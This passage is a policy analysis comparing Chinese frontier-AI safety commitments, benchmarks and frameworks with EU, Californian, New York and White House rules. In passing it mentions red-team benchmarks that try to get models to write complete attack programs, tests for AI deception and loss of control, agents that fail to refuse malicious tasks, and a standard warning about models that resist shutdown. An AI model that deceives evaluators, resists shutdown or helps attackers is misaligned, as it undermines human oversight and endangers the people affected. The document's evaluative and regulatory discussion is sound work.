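| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

These were tests of how models write code. CAICT built its benchmark by turning pieces of real open-source software into malicious requests, using 13 methods of attack. It has more than 15,000 test items in nine programming languages. One of CAICT's concerns was how often someone without expertise could get a model to produce a complete attack program. That rate is relevant to frontier safety because it measures how much a model helps an unskilled attacker.

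Eleven of the 15 models were rated medium or high risk, a poor result for companies that had promised rigorous testing seven months earlier. Because CAICT anonymised most of the results, the public can't tell which company made the two high-risk models. Alibaba must have made at least five of the eleven, since the other two companies had only six models in the test. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but it also spares them public pressure to fix a particular model.

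The ratings don't cover biological weapons or loss of control. CAICT added a frontier category to its benchmark in February 2026, with tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI called this the benchmark's most comprehensive overhaul so far, but said it was unclear when CAICT would run all the new tests. The programme announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of them.

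The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Tests of what an agent writes, the usual focus in China, would miss this problem.

### The missing frameworks

Compliance with the Seoul Commitments is easier to check, because a company has either published a safety framework or it hasn't. None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had done so by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American group that evaluates AI models, includes policies from 12 of the 17 other signatories. The remaining five, including France's Mistral and America's Inflection AI, had not kept the promise either. Three Chinese signatories are too few to support a general conclusion about Chinese firms.

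In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, assessed a different group of eight developers against the safety measures in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It found safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) or Alibaba Cloud. Of those three, only Z.ai was breaking a promise, because DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed the Seoul Commitments.

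A published framework can still be weak. The institute noted that xAI's safeguards were not linked to its thresholds. Companies can also change their policies, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

A company without a safety framework may still test its models. DeepSeek has reportedly evaluated its models for self-replication and offensive hacking without publishing the results, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The same paper cites a 2025 Concordia AI survey, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any results from risk evaluations. Unpublished tests may well make a model safer, but outsiders can't judge whether the tests were hard enough or whether a bad result would have changed what the company did.

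### A Chinese model for a safety framework

In July 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the closest Chinese counterpart to a frontier safety framework. They wrote it as an example for developers to adopt and have since updated it to version 2.0. Chinese companies could use it instead of copying an American document.

Version 1.0 sets two kinds of limit. A "yellow line" is an early warning. When a model approaches one, the developer adds protection and oversight before continuing. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to restrictions on further development or release. The limits cover offensive hacking, biological threats and loss of control.

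In biology, for example, one red line concerns models that make harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. The developer would first try to predict a planned model's abilities from the performance of smaller ones. Before release, it would run tests such as WMDP-Bio, which measures knowledge useful for making biological weapons, and LAB-Bench, which measures skill at biology research. It would keep monitoring the model after release. This process links test results to a decision, which the AIIA Commitments do not do, although the developer still has to judge which scores cross the red line.

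The laboratory and Concordia AI also used the framework, along with software from Britain's AI safety institute, to assess Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers called this a significant step for China, where evaluators had paid little attention to strategic deception or to biological and chemical weapons.

No major Chinese developer is known to have adopted the Shanghai framework. Searches by METR and the Future of Life Institute found no published policy of any kind from Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, DeepSeek or Alibaba, so any of the five following the framework at the end of 2025 was doing so privately.

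### Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3

The clearest case of a Chinese company changing a release because of a dangerous capability is Zhipu's GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026, Zhipu announced that it would hold back the new model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Zhipu would use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

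Zhipu worked with vetted security partners and published the model's scores on two tests of hacking ability, CyberGym and ExploitBench. These steps came closer to the Seoul promises than anything else Zhipu is known to have done. The company assessed a severe risk before release, told the public about it and accepted a two-week delay in a very competitive market. The delay gives the partners a chance to find and repair some flaws before attackers can use the model freely.

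But a delay is much weaker than a threshold that would stop a release. Zhipu fixed the length of the wait in advance, and neither Axios nor *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions a test result that would have made it keep the weights private. The article contrasts Zhipu's temporary guardrails with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of hacking. Those companies can withdraw access from a customer who abuses it, which Zhipu cannot do once someone has downloaded an open-weight model.

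## How the Chinese approach compares with legal mandates in Europe and the United States

Western lawmakers who want to regulate frontier AI must decide how much to leave to the developer. The law could require a company only to publish and follow its own safety framework, or it could also prescribe what the framework must contain. Suppose a company promises to withhold a model only if the model can shut down a national power grid without human help. If the law requires only publishing and following a framework, the company may set that threshold, however reckless, and breaks the law only by ignoring it. If the law also prescribes content, a regulator can reject the threshold as too high.

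California and New York let companies decide most of the content of their safety frameworks, while the European Union prescribes much of it. The US federal government relies on a voluntary pledge.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the European Commission can add other models. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and even if the model is open-weight.

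A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how companies can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply in another way. The safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The company defines tiers for each risk and explains which tiers it considers acceptable. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce that risk before putting the model on the market.

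Even in Europe, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. But it must submit its framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, which can challenge either document. Signatories must also report incidents quickly, for example within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and order the provider to restrict or recall it. It can also fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

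### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework and follow it. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, outside evaluation and the security of unreleased model weights, but the company decides what to promise on each.

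Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, a use that China's Interim Measures do not cover. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

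New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. New York still allows only 72 hours to report an incident, and it is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

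The thresholds would not cover some capable Chinese models. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters active at each step times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Newer models are larger, but California's $500 million revenue test also excludes some of their makers, such as Zhipu, whose 2025 revenue was far below that amount.

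### The White House pledge

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

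1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

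The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. A report by the state broadcaster China Central Television, *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), noted that it has no mechanism for enforcement or punishment. The AIIA Commitments also lack such a mechanism.

The signatories disagree with the White House about what should follow the pledge. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". The pledge says that laws might eventually make sense. Unlike the AIIA Commitments, it asks for outside auditors and a board committee, but neither document sets a risk threshold at which a company must stop.

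### Releasing a model that is good at hacking

Suppose New York's law is in force and a large developer is about to publish an open-weight model with strong hacking ability. The developer operates in all these places, has signed every voluntary document open to it, and exceeds every compute and revenue threshold.

| Instrument | Before release | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Notify the Commission, test hacking ability, bring the risk down to an acceptable level and submit a model report | The company, usually outside evaluators, and the AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible restriction or recall |
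| SB 53 | Follow its own framework and publish a summary of its risk assessments | The company; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The company, the new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Monitor hacking ability and have the controls audited | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
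| TC260 Framework | Nothing binding; advice to test the model and reduce risks | The company, and any regulator that uses the framework as a yardstick | No direct penalty |
| AIIA Commitments | Red-team the model, disclose its risks and take "appropriate" open-source precautions | The company, which reports to CAICT | No fine, some loss of standing |

Only the European rules let a regulator overrule the developer's judgement that the model is safe enough. But the Code lets a company submit its model report as late as the day of release, and a recall can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. To intervene before release, the Commission would have to act on earlier warnings, such as the notice that a developer must send within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold.

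California's law might have little effect on this release. It counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that mostly helps human hackers work faster could fall outside that definition. But if the company's framework promised to withhold such a model, releasing it would violate the law.

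In China, the company would have to make a filing if it also offered the model as a public chatbot. The required tests concern content, so the model could pass despite its hacking ability.

### Could state-led standards replace mandates?

China has produced detailed safety guidance without a frontier AI law, which suggests an argument for doing the same elsewhere:

1. The standards contain what a mandate would contain.
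2. Companies follow them because the state can punish companies by other means.
3. Outsiders can tell whether companies follow them.
4. Therefore, state-led standards can do the work of a mandate.

Wen Yuheng, the law professor who described the TC260 Framework as a yardstick for regulators, comes close to making this argument's claim about punishment. Trump and David Sacks share its conclusion that mandates are unnecessary, but their reason is that they trust the companies.

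The claim about content is easiest to defend for lists of risks. Version 3.0 of the TC260 Framework covers hacking, deception of evaluators and loss of control. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, writes that a September 2026 report with links to the CAC could pass for an American or European safety memo (Financial Times, published in Arabic by Al Bayan, 2026). The report calls for evaluation before deployment, for example, and considers a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence.

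However, a mandate also specifies who must do what, and when. California requires large developers to set a threshold, and Europe requires them to act on one, but TC260 requires neither. TC260 could plausibly add such duties later, as it did when its 2024 technical document grew into GB/T 45654, but it does not impose them today.

The state can punish companies, for example by delaying a developer's next filing, but filing is a legal requirement. If companies follow the standards because they fear losing permission to launch, the standards depend on a mandate rather than replace it. A government without such a licensing system would have much less to threaten companies with.

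The record on frontier safety is also discouraging, since Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI missed the Seoul deadline for their safety frameworks with no known penalty. Beijing might be stricter about its own priorities than about a promise companies made to foreign governments, but enforcement would then depend on frontier safety becoming one of those priorities in practice.

To judge whether Chinese companies keep their commitments, outsiders have only the examples the companies choose to publish and CAICT's mostly anonymous ratings. Western developers also write their own reports and can redact them, but California can penalise a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and the European Commission can demand the underlying documents. Chinese regulators may know more than they publish, but that doesn't help foreign governments or independent researchers check compliance.

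### Would Western mandates hand China the lead?

The opposite use of the Chinese example is more common in American politics:

1. China's rules on frontier risks are voluntary.
2. Its other AI rules cost developers little.
3. Mandates slow developers down.
4. Therefore, Western mandates would hand China the lead.

In his December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, Trump argued that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win a race with adversaries. OpenAI made a similar case to the White House in March 2025, when it asked for relief from state rules and warned of Chinese competition. Samm Sacks, a critic of this reasoning, objects to Western commentators who say that China cares only about protecting the Communist Party and use this as a pretext for blocking American safeguards.

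This argument conflicts with the previous one, because a politician can't consistently say both that China's standards work as well as law and that its developers are unrestrained. If informal pressure makes Chinese companies follow voluntary standards, calling those standards "voluntary" is misleading.

The first premise is still mostly right. Its critics can point to the ethics review measures of March 2026 and to the guidelines on agents that the CAC and other authorities issued in May. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the guidelines tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. Samm Sacks also cites a September decision by the Supreme People's Court that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injuries and property damage. All three constrain companies,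 and liability could become expensive, but none requires a company to set a threshold for severe risks or publish a safety framework.

The claim that China's other rules place little burden on companies is much weaker, since filing alone takes considerable work. Samm Sacks visited Chinese technology companies in the summer of 2026 and found many worried about a new rule addressing the risk that companion chatbots might lead users to harm themselves. Some had removed their agents from app stores as a precaution.

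These costs, however, fall on consumer products. A laboratory can train and study a powerful model without filing anything, and companies compete to build the most capable model at this research stage. This supports only a narrower claim, that Chinese rules place little burden on research. The consumer rules also show that Beijing accepts commercial costs for the sake of political control and social stability, so its restraint on frontier rules isn't a general aversion to regulation.

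Some mandates slow developers more than others. California mostly requires large companies to write down and follow the kinds of procedures that several of them had already published. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company with the full set of duties. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still signed the European Code. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

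A legal mandate would be pointless if it never delayed a release, and a delay could lose a company customers. But Zhipu accepted a two-week delay for GLM-5.3 without any law requiring it, so companies can bear a short wait in a competitive market. European law also applies to Chinese companies that offer sufficiently powerful models in Europe, so it doesn't burden only their Western rivals.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if the delay were long enough to change who leads. A law like California's, which requires companies to publish safety policies and follow them, is unlikely to cause such a delay. A rule that stopped the most capable models for a year might, and the argument would then deserve a serious answer, probably an agreement that includes China.

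### Is China moving towards mandates?

Chinese scholars have drafted laws that would bind frontier developers. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law in 2023, with a "negative list" of risky products and services that would need a government permit. In March 2024, a draft law by Zhang Linghan and other legal scholars proposed special supervision for "critical AI", a category that includes foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use. Neither draft has official status.

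The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law for submission to the national legislature. Its 2025 plan replaced that item with a vaguer reference to legislation for AI's "healthy development".

Interest in an AI law revived in 2026. On 31 July, the technology site IT之家 reported in *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state economic planning agency, would speed up work on the law. Its spokesman, Jiang Yi, called for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The Straits Times reported that in August a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

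The most ambitious plan came from an NDRC press conference on 3 November, where an official named Wang said China would prepare laws on data, computing power and algorithms, regulate important uses of AI, and write safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. This account comes from AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an aggregator's summary that draws on Bloomberg. The rules are likely to cover companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The summary does not include the text of the rules or a timetable.

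A Chinese report of the same event, 财闻's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对，共研安全治理标准* (2026), identifies the official as Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology. It quotes him about international work on safety standards, shared warnings and coordinated regulation, but doesn't mention life-cycle standards.

If the plan does cover development, it could fill the largest gap in Chinese regulation by letting officials set requirements for a model before its developer offers it to the public. The plan's effect will depend largely on whether the standards are mandatory (GB) or only recommended (GB/T), which is unclear from the reports.

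There are also contrary signs. In September, Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI that also described its development as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). The state-run Global Times dismissed Anthropic's calls to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic.

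These reactions make it unlikely that China will slow its developers at an American company's request. They are weaker evidence about how China will regulate its developers at home. TC260 published version 3.0, which warns about models that resist shutdown, on the same day as Guo's rebuke. Beijing can reject Amodei's account of the race and still regulate its own companies. However, a law requiring them to halt a dangerous model would be harder to reconcile with the NDRC's wish for fast AI development.
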